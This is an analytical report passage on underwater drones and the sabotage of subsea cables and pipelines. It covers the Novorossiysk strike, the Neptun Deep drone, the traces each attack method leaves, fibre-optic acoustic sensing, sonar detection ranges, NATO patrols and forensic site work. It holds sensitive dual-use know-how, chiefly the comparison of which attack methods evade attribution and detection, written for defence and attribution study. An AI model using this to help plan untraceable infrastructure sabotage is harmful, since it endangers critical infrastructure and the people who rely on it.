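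### Ukraine's strike at Novorossiysk

The clearest recent example of an armed UUV reaching its target comes from the Black Sea. On 15 December 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said its Sub Sea Baby underwater drones had hit a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk. Moscow denied that the strike caused any damage (Marine Technology News, *Ukraine Says Underwater Drones Hit Submarine, Russia Denies Damage*, 2025). The target was a diesel-electric Kilo-class boat, according to Plunkett and Barton's *Ukraine claims successful UUV strike on Russian Kilo-class submarine*.

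SBU footage shows a large explosion in the water beside the pier. At the time, TWZ's *Ukraine Claims World's First Underwater Drone Attack On Russian Submarine* was cautious about whether the weapon had been an underwater drone. Later images showed another submarine being towed away while the one near the blast stayed in place, and DefenseMirror's *Russian Submarine Damaged after Ukrainian Underwater Drone Strike?* took this as a sign that it could not be moved. This evidence makes serious damage likely. Ukraine's claim that the weapon was an underwater drone is plausible, but the support for it comes mainly from Ukraine itself.

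If that account is correct, the navigation was impressive. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton points out in NV's *Analyst explains how Ukrainian underwater drone struck Russian Kilo-class submarine* that the vehicle had to pass ships, barges and other obstacles at the harbour entrance and then turn back sharply towards its target. It probably hit the stern. The vehicle may not have done all this by itself, since a craft near the surface can receive satellite positions and even commands. A submarine tied to a pier is also easier to find than a cable, because it is much bigger and shows up in satellite images.

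Ukraine announced the attack and released the film, so nobody had to investigate who was responsible, and the dispute was over the damage. A state at war often wants the credit for an operation like this, so the Novorossiysk attack is better evidence of what UUVs can do than of how well they conceal who owns them.

### The drone near Neptun Deep

On the morning of 20 August 2026, a merchant ship reported a small marine drone drifting near Neptun Deep, an offshore gas field that Romania is developing in the Black Sea. Romania sent F-16 fighters, and one hit the drone with its cannon a few hundred metres from the works, according to *Dronă marină încărcată cu explozibil, distrusă de un F-16 românesc* (Dumitru, 2026). A ship then finished destroying it. The defence minister confirmed that the drone had contained explosives.

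The explosive drone that an F-16 destroyed near a European gas field was probably an uncrewed surface vessel, although some coverage could leave the impression of an underwater attack on a pipeline. The detail about the merchant ship in *An F-16 destroyed an explosive drone near the giant European gas field* (Williams, 2026) implies that the drone was on the surface, as does the pilot's use of a cannon. Some doubt remains because reports from that day did not name the type of drone, and a UUV can float after a breakdown.

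Who sent the drone is less certain. The defence minister gave no origin for it but said that Ukraine had denied owning it. President Nicușor Dan blamed Russia the same day, as MarineLink's *Romanian Fighter Jets Destroy Marine Drone Near Neptun Deep Project* (2026) reported, and the Russian government made no immediate comment. Romania therefore made a political attribution before publishing a technical one.

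Russia was a reasonable suspect. Nine days earlier, Romanian army divers had destroyed two drifting Gerberas, a type of Russian aerial drone, in the same area. But there are many stray weapons in the Black Sea, and a Ukrainian surface drone has washed up in Romania before. If this drone was drifting, it may not have been aimed at the gas field. Romania sent a coastguard ship with bomb-disposal specialists to recover and examine the remains. Shooting the drone was sensible because several hundred people were working nearby, but it reduced the evidence that could have shown who launched it and whether the gas field was the target.

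An intact wreck can reveal a lot about who sent it. In November 2026, someone attacked a Russian warship at Benghazi, Libya, and local people photographed a disabled surface drone. *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified* (Sutton, 2026) uses the photograph to identify the drone as a Ukrainian design that its makers had displayed at an arms show, and concludes that Ukraine was almost certainly behind the attack. The conclusion is persuasive because few others would have that boat and a reason to use it there. Investigators would learn much less from the wreck of a widely sold survey AUV.

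### Has a UUV ever attacked a cable or pipeline?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a UUV damaging a cable or pipeline. Anchors caused the damage in the best-documented Baltic cases, and German prosecutors say that divers placed the Nord Stream bombs. Hamas tried to reach offshore installations and failed. A covert attack could still have been mistaken for an anchor fault, but the number of faults each year has been steady, so many such attacks are unlikely.

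Baker refers to a Nordic investigation in 2023 that found Russian vessels mapping seabed infrastructure in the North and Baltic seas with uncrewed vehicles. More recently, the US Congressional Research Service reported that Russian specialist submarines had surveyed infrastructure in and around British waters, according to Langford (2026), in *Russian vessels mapping UK undersea cables*. Mapping does not show that anyone has cut a cable or pipeline. It could be preparation for an attack, but a navy would also do it to find military sensors or a place to tap a cable.

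### What each method leaves behind

The table compares four ways of damaging a cable or pipeline. It assumes the attackers are competent but not perfect and the victim can search the site.

| Evidence | Anchor drag | Diver team | ROV | AUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS track | Usually crosses the damage at the right time | Boat was near the site, but may have no AIS | Support vessel was close by while the ROV worked | Support vessel may have been far away, or there was none |
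| Crew | Aboard the ship that did the damage | Divers and boat crew, who may have left before a bomb went off | Pilot and deck crew, usually on the support vessel | Launch team and planners, none of them at the scene |
| Radio or other control link | The ship's normal calls and messages | The boat's calls and messages | A tether to the vessel, plus the vessel's own messages | None needed after launch; perhaps a few short messages |
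| Launch site | The port the ship left | A harbour where people may remember the boat | The support vessel and its home port | Any ship, submarine or harbour within range |
| Wreckage | Anchor, chain and a long furrow | Tools, diving gear or bomb fragments | A piece of tether, or the ROV if the tether breaks | The vehicle, if it fails or the attackers abandon it |
| Purchase records | Ship's ownership and insurance papers | Boat hire, diving gear and explosives | The ROV, its winch and the hire of a ship | The vehicle, its parts and its testing |

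An anchor drag is the easiest method to trace to a ship, but also the easiest to explain as an accident. Damage done by divers or robots cannot be explained that way if it leaves a bomb crater or a clean cut, but investigators may struggle to place anyone at the scene. An attacker therefore has to choose between making intent harder to prove and making the culprit harder to identify.

An AUV is more likely than an ROV or a diver to be left behind as evidence. A ship's crew can often pull a broken ROV back by its tether, and a diver can swim back to the boat, but an AUV that gets stuck stays where it is. Mathewson counted at least four cases by 2021 in which a state, an armed group or fishermen ended up with somebody else's vehicle. The owner may still be able to deny involvement by saying that the vehicle was stolen or had strayed off course.

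A system can also fit more than one column. Marine Technology News describes the Barracuda, a tethered mine-clearing vehicle made by the American company RTX and operated from an uncrewed boat. If someone used such a pair against a pipeline, the boat would still have to be nearby, but nobody would be aboard either craft. Investigators could look for the boat's radio or satellite link to its operators ashore, which a long-range AUV would not need.

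### What autonomy adds to having no crew

Using a remotely operated vehicle (ROV) instead of divers removes only some of the evidence of an attack. An ROV lets the attackers work at depths divers cannot reach, and no diver risks drowning. It also means that investigators cannot find divers' equipment or obtain their testimony. But the support vessel still has to be there when the damage happens, so investigators who identify it have a crew to question, much as they did with the Eagle S.

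An autonomous vehicle is harder to trace to its operator for two reasons. It needs no continuous control link, so there may be no tether or signal leading back to the operator. It can also do the damage long after launch, which greatly increases the number of ships that investigators have to consider.

If an ROV's support vessel has to stay within two kilometres of the damage, investigators have about 13 square kilometres to check at a known time. An AUV with the Sea Dart's endurance, travelling one way at three knots, could have come from anywhere within about 105 kilometres, an area of roughly 35,000 square kilometres, which is larger than the Gulf of Finland. Its operators could have launched it at any point in the previous 19 hours. For an AUV with a range of 2,200 kilometres, the search would cover the entire Baltic and most of the ports around it.

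The real number of suspects would be smaller, because coastlines block some routes, currents make others unlikely, and some ships cannot launch a vehicle. A vehicle that waited on the seabed for weeks would widen the search again.

Attackers can delay an explosion without an autonomous vehicle, as the timers on the Nord Stream bombs showed, but whoever planted those bombs had to take them to the pipelines. An autonomous underwater vehicle lets attackers stay far from the target as well as leave before the damage occurs, so even a complete list of the boats that visited the site might not include theirs.

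Autonomy cannot remove the need to prepare for an attack. A more autonomous vehicle probably needs more testing, because nobody can correct its mistakes during the operation. Intelligence services then have more to discover before an attack, although the police have less to find afterwards. A country with good intelligence services may therefore cope much better than one that relies on its coastguard.

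### Will underwater drones replace anchors?

Baker thinks underwater vehicles will make attribution harder, but also writes that "we remain far from replacing divers or meandering anchors with robots". The sceptics' basic argument is that an old cargo ship is cheaper. It already has an anchor, a crew and a commercial reason to cross the cables, and it can damage several in one voyage, as the Eagle S did with five. A UUV has to find each cable separately, and an expensive one may be lost on its first mission.

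Aitken adds that deep-water sabotage takes skill and specialised equipment. The selection and pay of GUGI's crews support this. In the Soviet period, candidates had to be officers with five years in the submarine service, and they then had to pass a course based on cosmonaut training. By 2012, GUGI personnel were earning around $20,000 a month, according to *Stalking the Seabed*. A state that uses an uncrewed vehicle doesn't have to send such people to the seabed, but it still needs engineers and seafarers who can make the vehicle work there.

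Support vessels leave traces, too. Western forces watch Russian survey ships, and the motherships of GUGI's small submarines are probably about as easy to detect as the older submarines Russia converted to make them. In April 2026, Britain's defence minister announced that British forces and allies including Norway had tracked two Russian special-mission submarines (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *House of GUGI*, 2026). They could do so because the submarines and their bases were already of interest. A hired fishing boat carrying a small AUV would be much harder to pick out.

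Danylyuk disagrees most sharply with the sceptics on this point. He argues that Russia could build a fairly small and inexpensive vehicle for depths of roughly 1,000 to 2,500 metres, and that a small civilian vessel could deliver it. If so, the attackers would need neither a nuclear submarine nor a well-known spy ship. Aitken's point about surveys still applies, but a state that has spent years mapping cables has already done much of that work.

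Neither Danylyuk nor Aitken offers a demonstration. Danylyuk gives no price and cites no test of such a vehicle against a cable, while Aitken describes the difficulty of the task mainly from experience with naval operations. Commercial AUVs already survey cables and pipelines, so they can find them. Doing so from a small boat, unnoticed and on the first try, is harder. A capable navy could probably do it now. For an armed group, a shallow pipeline near its own coast is a more realistic target.

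Danylyuk's proxies would also restore some of the evidence that uncrewed vehicles remove. A recruited crew needs money, a boat and instructions, and its members may talk if the police catch them. They could still protect Russia if they did not know who had really hired them. Investigators could then identify the people aboard, as in the Fitburg case, but not a government behind them.

Anchors may become less attractive as more crews go to prison. Aitken argued that the method will work only for a limited time, because repeated use makes denials less believable. But the Fitburg verdict punished only a captain and a bosun, and a state that wanted to use an anchor could hire another crew. The excuse of an accident also remains plausible, since several European governments reportedly believe that most of the Baltic damage was accidental.

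An attacker that uses a UUV in deep water gives up the excuse that a ship's anchor damaged the cable by accident, and in shallow water dragging an anchor can be cheaper. UUVs therefore seem most useful to an attacker that needs to break a particular cable, or one beyond the reach of anchors, and cares more about hiding its identity than about hiding the attack.

An attacker might have more reason to use uncrewed vehicles in a war. Danylyuk worries most about simultaneous attacks on several transatlantic cables at the start of a conflict with NATO, when there would be too few repair ships to cope. Anchors would be poorly suited to such attacks, but a group of deep-diving vehicles might work well. However, if the cables failed while Russian forces were attacking a NATO country, most people would guess that Russia was responsible even if no vehicle were recovered.

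## Detecting and identifying a vehicle near a cable or pipeline

An AUV can operate without a crew at the scene or a support vessel nearby, but it still has to go to the cable or pipeline. If a sensor there recorded it, investigators would have a time, a place and perhaps a sound to compare with the sounds of known vehicles. Companies and navies have tested several such sensors since 2025, but most published results concern ships, which are much louder than a small electric vehicle.

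### How an optical fibre picks up vibrations

A data cable can itself serve as a sensor. In distributed acoustic sensing (DAS), an instrument called an interrogator is connected to one end of an optical fibre and uses laser light to detect vibrations along it.

The interrogator sends a short pulse of light into the fibre, and tiny irregularities all along the glass scatter a little of it back. As in fault location, the travel time gives the distance. Light that returns after 0.2 milliseconds was scattered 20 kilometres away.

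When sound or movement reaches the fibre, it stretches and squeezes the glass very slightly. Light from beyond the stretched section then travels a slightly longer path, so its waves arrive at a different point in their cycle, known as their phase. The interrogator compares the phase of the light returning from the two ends of a short section, often about 10 metres long. The change in phase is

Δφ = 4πnξLε / λ

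where L is the length of the section, ε is the strain (the stretch as a fraction of that length) and λ is the laser's wavelength. The refractive index of the glass, n, is about 1.47, and ξ, about 0.78, corrects for the way stretching alters that index. At the usual wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, stretching a 10-metre section by 10 nanometres, the width of a few dozen atoms, changes the phase by about five degrees.

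The interrogator repeats the measurement hundreds or thousands of times a second, which gives something like the output of a long row of microphones. Software then separates each recording into its component frequencies and compares the pattern with examples that people have labelled as ships, anchors or background noise. Overlapping sounds make this harder. Idrissi (2026) describes fin whale calls and ship noise reaching the same stretch of cable at the same time.

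*Vessel Detection and Localization Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing* (Ramirez-Torres, Macias-Guarasa and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual range of commercial systems as a few tens of kilometres and their resolution as a few metres. Specially coded pulses can extend the range well past 100 kilometres. The manufacturer Alcatel Submarine Networks gives a range of more than 150 kilometres on low-loss fibre in *Fiber Sensing Distributed Acoustic Sensing (DAS)*. Longer range lowers the highest frequency a simple system can record, because the system has to wait for light to return from the far end before it sends the next pulse. Over 150 kilometres that takes 1.5 milliseconds, so the system can send at most about 670 pulses a second and cannot properly record vibrations above about 330 hertz.

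Even with an interrogator at each end, about 700 kilometres in the middle of a 1,000-kilometre cable would go unmonitored. The amplifiers in long cables also usually stop the scattered light from getting back. Scientists from the University of Washington and Nokia Bell Labs have tested a way around this on an American research cable. According to the Ocean Observatories Initiative's *Multi-Span Fiber Sensing Expands Reach of OOI Regional Cabled Array*, their system extends sensing along the full length of a cable. If it works on commercial routes too, DAS could cover the deep water where cables lie unburied and few ships pass.

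### Ten days of ships in the North Sea

Ramirez-Torres and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of DAS for protecting cables. They used a 28-kilometre fibre off Zeebrugge, Belgium, which its owner had installed to monitor a wind farm's power cable. The fibre lies under an average of 4.7 metres of sediment. For ten days in June 2023, an interrogator treated it as 2,774 separate sensors and sampled each one 3,125 times a second.

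The researchers focused on 2.5 kilometres of the fibre, where it crosses a busy shipping channel. They cut the recordings into 74,771 ten-second windows and used AIS to work out how far away the nearest ship was in each. They trained a machine-learning model on nine days of recordings and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every day had been the test day.

The model classified each time window by whether any ship was within a kilometre of the cable. Its overall F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms in one number, was just over 90%, but this includes windows with no ship nearby, which were easier to classify. The model detected 80% of the windows in which a ship was within a kilometre, and 89% of its alarms were correct. It can miss some windows and still detect the ship, because a ship at ten knots stays within range for about six minutes, or nearly 40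 windows.

For ships within a kilometre, the model's distance estimates were off by 141 metres on average. The group's companion paper, *A Distributed Acoustic Sensing Dataset for Vessel Detection and Localization* (2026), reports a simpler model with an average error of 171 metres at that range and 830 metres for ships at all distances. This accuracy is enough to warn a cable owner that a ship is close, but it may not be enough to identify the ship in a busy channel.

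AIS is also an awkward standard for judging a system that is supposed to find ships without AIS. If the fibre had detected a ship with its AIS signal switched off, the test would have counted that correct detection as a false alarm. Some of the error in distance may also come from AIS, because most ships in the data reported their positions only every one to three minutes, and a ship at the average speed moves about 315 metres in a minute.

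Neither paper tested a UUV. All the labelled targets were vessels broadcasting AIS, and even the fishing boats averaged 22 metres in length. The results also come from one cable and might differ with another seabed or burial depth.

### An ROV in a German lake

Anhaus, Poole and colleagues (2026), in *Towards unmanned vehicle detection using distributed acoustic sensing*, tested DAS on an underwater vehicle. In October 2025, they laid 1,232 metres of fibre along the bed and shore of a lake in northern Germany. They then drove a BlueROV2, a small commercial ROV, above a 120-metre stretch of it in less than nine metres of water, occasionally ramming the cable to imitate an attack.

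The blows showed up clearly, but they disturbed about 30 metres of fibre, so the team could not locate them more precisely than that. The ROV's propellers also produced tones, including ones at 57 and 172 hertz. These fit the design of the thrusters, which have three blades each and turn 51 to 60 times a second, depending on the voltage. The researchers found similar tones in YouTube videos of the same model.

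Anhaus and colleagues' automatic detector raised 20 alarms while the ROV was near the fibre close to shore. A recording from the middle of the lake contained no recognisable ROV tones, and they concluded that more distant activity is harder to detect. They are also unsure how to interpret some of the tones, because part of the pattern around the peaks does not fit the simple explanation of turning blades.

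The test makes it plausible that DAS could register a UUV working on a cable, but the conditions were favourable. The lake had no merchant ships, the fibre lay on the bed instead of under metres of sediment, and the researchers knew when and where to look. The North Sea model would have missed the tone at 172 hertz because it used only frequencies between 4 and 98 hertz. An attacker may not ram the cable, but gentler contact could still be detectable. In Tom's Hardware's *New undersea cable tech listens for sabotage*, a manager at the sensor company AP Sensing describes a test in which a diver's light touch produced a clear signal. AP Sensing staff also took part in the lake study, so both results come at least partly from a company that sells the equipment.

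### Why a quiet vehicle is so hard to hear

Sonar engineers calculate whether a sensor can hear a source with the passive sonar equation. "Passive" means that the sensor only listens. The quantities are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 20 decibels is a tenfold change in sound pressure:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

The source level, SL, is the loudness of the source at one metre. Transmission loss, TL, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor, and NL is the background noise level. Array gain, AG, is the improvement from combining several sensors. The detection threshold, DT, is how far the signal must stand out from the noise before a person or a computer can recognise it. Adding AG to SL and subtracting TL, NL and DT gives the signal excess, SE, and the sensor detects the source if SE is zero or more.

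In open water, sound spreads out over a growing sphere. The transmission loss is then 20 log₁₀ r, where r is the distance in metres. Suppose a ship has a source level of 180 decibels and an AUV is 60 decibels quieter, at 120. The background noise is 95 decibels, the array gain is 5 and the detection threshold is 10. The sensor can just hear the ship when

TL = 180 − 95 + 5 − 10 = 80 decibels,

which corresponds to 10,000 metres. For the AUV, the same calculation allows a loss of only 20 decibels, or 10 metres. A source 60 decibels quieter is therefore audible at only a thousandth of the distance, whatever the noise, gain and threshold happen to be.

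A level of 180 decibels is realistic for a large merchant ship, but 120 for the AUV is an assumption. Navies keep such figures secret, and a commercial survey vehicle may well be louder. Marine Technology News suggests that even the propulsion of very large UUVs may be detectable only at close range.

The difference greatly affects the cost of monitoring a cable. A navy needs five hydrophones (underwater microphones) to cover 100 kilometres of cable if each can detect a ship 10 kilometres away, but 5,000 if each has to detect the AUV at 10 metres. Combining hydrophones into arrays helps, but under ideal conditions it takes 100 of them to gain 20 decibels, which would extend the range for detecting the AUV from 10 metres to 100.

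DAS avoids part of this problem, because an attacker has to come to the cable. A range of ten metres is enough to record a vehicle while it cuts a cable or places a charge. That is probably too late to stop the attack, but the recording could help establish when it happened and what carried it out. DAS can do the same for a pipeline only if a suitable fibre runs beside it.

### Sound in the shallow Baltic

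Spherical spreading is a poor model for the Baltic, which has an average depth of 52 metres (Andrade Santos, 2026, *Undersea Warfare in the 21st Century*). After a short distance, sound has reached both the surface and the seabed and can spread only sideways. The loss then grows more slowly, in the ideal case as 10 log₁₀ r. In practice, the seabed absorbs some of the sound and waves scatter it, so engineers often use a formula between this and spherical spreading, such as 15 log₁₀ r.

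If that compromise applies beyond the first 50 metres, the ship in the example would be audible at almost 60 kilometres instead of 10. The AUV would still be audible at only 10 metres, because its sound has barely begun to reach the surface and seabed at that distance. Shallow water therefore brings the sensor more noise from distant ships without making a quiet vehicle nearby any louder, and the extra noise can reduce the range at which the sensor hears the vehicle.

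Layers of different temperature and salinity also complicate detection. Sound bends towards water where it travels more slowly, so a warm surface layer in summer can send it down into the seabed, while colder water between two warmer layers can channel it over long distances. A hydrophone might detect a ship far away but miss a much closer vehicle on the other side of a layer. Its range may also change with the seasons.

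A vehicle that uses sonar to look for a cable emits more sound that could reveal it. Marine Technology News gives the frequency of one type of high-resolution sonar as 60 to 120 kilohertz, which is far too high for distributed acoustic sensing (DAS) to detect. A suitable hydrophone could detect it, but water absorbs such high frequencies within a few kilometres. A vehicle lying on the seabed with its motor off makes almost no sound, so a sensor would have to detect it arriving, leaving or working.

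### Other ways to watch a cable

Polarisation sensing is cheaper than DAS and works over longer distances. Bending or shaking a cable changes the direction in which light waves in its fibres oscillate. Receivers on modern data cables already track these changes to read the data. But the receiver measures the combined effect of everything along the route, so an operator may learn that something disturbed the cable without learning where. In 2025, Eindhoven University of Technology and two companies combined this method with DAS and temperature sensing on a working link between Norway and the Yme offshore platform.

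Hydrophones respond to a wider range of frequencies than DAS, and an array of them can show which direction a sound comes from. They are most useful around a fixed site, such as a platform or a harbour entrance. They may miss an underwater glider because it moves without a propeller.

Active sonar emits sound and listens for the echo, so being quiet doesn't hide a vehicle. But the sound spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. Under spherical spreading, doubling the range weakens the echo by 12 decibels, compared with six for sound travelling one way. Rocks, fish and rubbish also return echoes, and an attacker who picks up the sonar's signal knows that somebody is looking. In February 2026, Teledyne Marine placed an active sonar on a frame in Gothenburg harbour to detect and track AUVs and ROVs. Defense Advancement's *Teledyne Marine Proved Advanced Sonar Navigation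 at SeaSEC Challenge* calls the demonstration successful, but it follows the manufacturer's account.

Patrolling AUVs can photograph a cable, scan it with sonar and compare the images with an earlier survey. This is a good way to find an explosive charge or a vehicle waiting on the seabed. But at three knots, an AUV covers about 130 kilometres a day, so it would need more than a week to inspect a 1,000-kilometre cable once. An attacker could come and go between visits. The American company Anduril offers a stationary alternative called Seabed Sentry, a sonar-equipped device that can stay on the seabed for months.

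### Trials against navy teams

The Seabed Security Experimentation Centre (SeaSEC), which belongs to the defence ministries of six northern European countries, tests such equipment against people playing attackers. At the Gothenburg event, companies had two 90-minute runs to try to enter part of the harbour unnoticed. Navy Leaders' *Harbour Protection Challenge Day Provides Unrivalled Real-World Experience* (2026) reports that the companies were also supposed to map the defenders' sensors. A real attacker would want such a map too, because it would show which areas the sensors don't cover.

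SeaSEC held a larger trial off Rostock, Germany, in April 2026. More than 50 companies and about 100 military and police personnel took part, according to *Two Weeks in the Baltic Sea* by Systematic, whose software displayed the combined data. Navy teams interfered with a real power cable and approached a simulated offshore platform.

Alcatel Submarine Networks' *ASN at SeaSEC DATA2SEA 2026* (2026) describes the results as very good. The company's DAS system distinguished anchor dragging, trawling and deliberate interference from ordinary traffic, and alerts reached the control centre within seconds. The sensors around the platform detected every simulated intrusion. But the company does not say how many intrusions were simulated or how many involved UUVs. It also omits the rate of false alarms, without which the detection rate does not show how well the sensors distinguish intrusions from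 other activity.

The account is more convincing on combining sensors. Partners compared the DAS alerts with AIS data, sonar contacts and pictures from uncrewed boats. If a fibre registers a disturbance, AIS shows no ship nearby and sonar finds a small moving object, the three together are much stronger evidence of a UUV than any one alone.

### From a contact to a name

When a sensor detects an unknown object at a certain place and time, sonar operators call it a contact. Investigators can classify the contact as a UUV if it has propeller tones or moves in a way that a seal or a fish would not, but they still don't know whose it is.

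A recording like the one from the lake test may reveal little about who owns a vehicle. If it were made near a cable, an investigator could conclude that a BlueROV2, or something with similar thrusters, had been there, but Blue Robotics sells that model to many customers. The tones also change with thruster speed, and an owner could fit different propellers. To identify a particular vehicle, the investigator would need a peculiarity in its sound, such as one caused by a damaged blade, and an earlier recording of the same vehicle for comparison.

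Navies have such recordings of many submarines because they have followed them for years. They are much less likely to have one of a new AUV that has only run in its owner's waters.

A contact can also lead investigators to a support vessel. If they know when a vehicle reached a cable, they know what time to search back from in ship tracks, but not in which direction. Two monitored cables would narrow the search considerably. If cables 20 kilometres apart register the same tones 3.6 hours apart, the vehicle was moving from one to the other at about three knots. Investigators can extend that course backwards and look for ships that crossed it, much as they compare AIS tracks with a series of cable faults. However, the vehicle may have changed course, and crossing the projected course does not prove that a ship launched it.

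Without a matching signature or a support vessel, investigators need to recover the vehicle or a piece of it. They can also use detection data to work out which part of the seabed to search and how soon they need to get there.

### What the patrols have achieved

Andrade Santos writes that surveillance of cables still relies mainly on AIS, supplemented by coastal radar, cameras and patrols. These methods are better suited to detecting ships that drag their anchors than submerged vehicles. In January 2025, the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European countries, activated Nordic Warden, which combines joint patrols with an AI-based system for sharing threat data. NATO followed with Baltic Sentry, which uses ships, aircraft and drones. In October 2026, the Pentagon announced that nearly 50 US Marines would join Finnish forces in the operation, according to The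 New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. deploys Marines to the Baltic Sea* (2026).

The most useful improvement so far is a faster response. In June 2026 a NATO spokesman said the alliance had cut its response time to suspicious incidents in the Baltic from 17 hours to one, according to the Ukrainian news site European Pravda. An AUV moving at three knots can get 94 kilometres away in 17 hours, which leaves about 28,000 square kilometres to search. In one hour it can get less than six kilometres away, which leaves about 100 square kilometres. A few ships and aircraft could search that area if somebody noticed the vehicle or the damage at once. The faster response would not help if the vehicle had left a charge with a timer of several days.

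NATO's claim to have prevented sabotage is weaker. The spokesman said that there had been no significant cases of deliberate sabotage between January 2025 and January 2026. But the Fitburg damaged two cables on 31 December 2025, and a Finnish court has since ruled that this was sabotage. The C-Lion1 cable between Finland and Germany was also damaged in February 2025, though that may have been an accident.

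Even a year without serious incidents would have been weak evidence of deterrence. If such incidents happened at random about twice a year, roughly one year in seven would have none. Patrols may also have made crews more careful with their anchors, which would be useful but is different from deterring a state. Nobody has reported that Baltic Sentry or Nordic Warden detected a hostile UUV, and their public record doesn't show how many they might have missed.

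Allied forces have had more success tracking Russian special-mission submarines. Tom's Hardware's *UK navy tracked three Russian submarines near undersea cables* reports that the British operation announced in April 2026 lasted a month and followed three boats, two of them from GUGI. The British defence minister said the submarines had tried to survey cables and pipelines and left without damaging any.

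In September, *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (MarineLink, 2026), a Reuters story, gave more details. Two unnamed Western officials said that GUGI submersibles near Svalbard had been practising the new method of disabling cables, a secret weapon designed to leave no traces, and that British, Norwegian and American forces confronted them before they finished. The Reuters story describes a rehearsal, while *NATO allies foil Russian operation to cut undersea cables* (Ruberry, 2026) presents the incident as an attempted attack. The Reuters account seems more reliable because it is more specific.

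If the officials are right, the allies detected deep-diving craft working in remote Arctic waters. That is impressive, even though the allies were already interested in GUGI's vessels.

Other programmes aim to watch larger areas with fewer crewed ships. Britain's Atlantic Bastion is meant to link uncrewed vehicles and seabed sensors with warships and aircraft in the North Atlantic, but no measured results appear to be public. France has monitored the seabed under Operation Calliope since 2022 and is developing its own UUVs. NATO has formed Arctic Sentry to bring together its surveillance in the far north, according to *Cutting the Bow Wave* (2026), a magazine from CJOS COE, a NATO-accredited naval centre.

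### Ships that slow down or drift

Because a UUV is hard to detect, analysts also look for ships that might have launched one, using signs of odd behaviour like those Windward found in the Gulf of Oman. Counts of such ships can help planners decide where to send a patrol, but are much less useful for working out what anyone intended.

Innocent ships also slow down or drift, for instance because of engine trouble or bad weather. Ramirez-Torres and colleagues counted 1,033 passages in ten days over the 2.5 kilometres of North Sea cable and its immediate surroundings. Software that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent passages would produce about one suspect a day there. Real attacks are so rare that nearly all the suspects would be innocent.

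The count can rise without any increase in hostile activity. Other causes could be heavier traffic, a congested port, or the company's switch to better satellite data. An analyst would need to compare the count near cables with the count in similar waters without cables.

Counting only the ships near cables would also miss a ship that launched a long-range AUV from far away. Analysts could monitor a wider area, but they would then include far more innocent ships.

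### False alarms and the cost of keeping recordings

The North Sea results give an idea of how many false alarms a DAS operator might face. The model falsely detected a nearby ship in about 5% of the windows without one, or roughly 250 windows a day for 2.5 kilometres of cable. Many of these windows were probably consecutive or involved ships just over a kilometre away, so the number of separate false alarms would be lower. But a system sensitive enough to detect a small AUV would have to react to much weaker signals, which are common in the sea.

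The coastguard must also decide how to respond to each alarm. Sending a boat every time soon costs more than the sensor. Waiting for a second sensor to confirm the alarm saves money but gives the vehicle time to leave. Shephard Media's *Subsea surveillance* (2026) observes that expensive crewed ships, fixed arrays and occasional patrols cannot easily cover the areas that now need watching.

Processing the data takes fairly little computing power. An ordinary workstation took 3.7 seconds to process each ten-second window from 250 of the North Sea sensors, so four or five such workstations could probably handle the whole 28 kilometres. Storage is a bigger problem. Britain's National Oceanography Centre (2026) says that one fibre-optic cable can generate up to 86 terabytes of data a day, and few owners will keep that much for long.

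How long owners keep the full recording matters for attribution. If a UUV leaves a charge that explodes three weeks later, the useful recording is three weeks old. Owners could store summaries instead. The processed North Sea data take up about 14 gigabytes for ten days of recording over 2.5 kilometres, which is manageable. But these summaries contain only the frequencies the researchers expected to need for ships, and somebody investigating a UUV might need others. A sensible compromise would be to keep the full recording for a few weeks and the summaries for longer.

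An owner who installs DAS for another reason may be able to share the expense. For example, *Use of Fibre Optic Cables for Monitoring Continuous Low-Frequency Underwater Noise* (Mannherz, Jacobs and Tougaard, 2026) describes a trial of DAS for environmental monitoring in Denmark.

### Who gets to see the recordings

Cable owners have the fibre, the exact route and the fault data, while navies have sonar recordings and intelligence about foreign vessels. Investigators would do best with all of this evidence, but both owners and navies have reasons not to share it.

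Companies worry about turning their cables into military equipment. Andrade Santos notes that a cable used for military purposes, including sensing, is more likely to be targeted in a conflict. Owners also guard their routes. The owner of the North Sea fibre did not allow the researchers to publish the route, the raw recordings or the full AIS data, so outsiders can repeat the machine-learning work but cannot check it against the original signals. This is a sensible precaution against sabotage, but if an attribution were disputed, other governments would have to rely on the owner's word.

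An attacker may also be able to learn what a sensing cable detects. Andrade Santos describes a proposed attack in which somebody would do this by sending light of a particular wavelength into the fibre. Researchers have shown this only in simulations.

Navies have a stronger reason for secrecy. A UUV's owner would learn from a published recording roughly where the sensor was, how well it worked and which sound gave the vehicle away. The owner could then change the propeller or choose another route. When Britain announced in April that it had tracked the Russian submarines, the defence minister would not say exactly where it had happened or which cables were involved. Better sensors may therefore make a government more confident about who was responsible without giving it much more evidence it can publish, which limits their value for deterrence.

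The same fibre that records a foreign vehicle may also record the country's own submarines. Plans for international cables with built-in scientific sensors have met security objections over the data the sensors might gather. Eindhoven University of Technology needed a Norwegian permit for its measurements. A navy that wants companies to listen for intruders may also want to decide which recordings those companies can keep.

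## Examining the damage and a recovered vehicle

Governments can publish little of what their sensors record, which makes physical evidence from the seabed more valuable. Several laboratories can examine the same piece of broken pipe without learning where any hydrophones are located. If the attackers also lost their vehicle, investigators may be able to find out who built it, who bought it and where its last voyage began.

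### Securing and mapping the site

Investigators first need to keep other people away from the site. After the Nord Stream explosions of 26 September 2022, the Swedish authorities closed off the damaged area in Sweden's exclusive economic zone. The Swedish Security Service began examining it the following weekend, with help from the coastguard, the armed forces and the police. According to the Service's *Strengthened suspicions of gross sabotage in Baltic Sea* (2022), investigators removed some objects from the site.

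The trade publication EnergyWatch reported that the authorities then lifted the cordon. On 28 October, the Swedish Security Service's *Additional crime scene investigation of Nord Stream pipelines* (2022) announced that the prosecutor wanted a further examination. By then the site had been open for about three weeks, so a defence lawyer could suggest that someone had planted whatever investigators found on a return visit.

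Investigators map the site before collecting evidence. A survey ship first sweeps the area with side-scan sonar, which sends sound sideways and shows objects by the shadows they cast. Multibeam sonar measures the depth along a fan of narrow beams, which reveals craters and furrows. A magnetometer can detect steel under the sediment. An ROV then films the site from several angles so that software can combine the pictures into a three-dimensional model.

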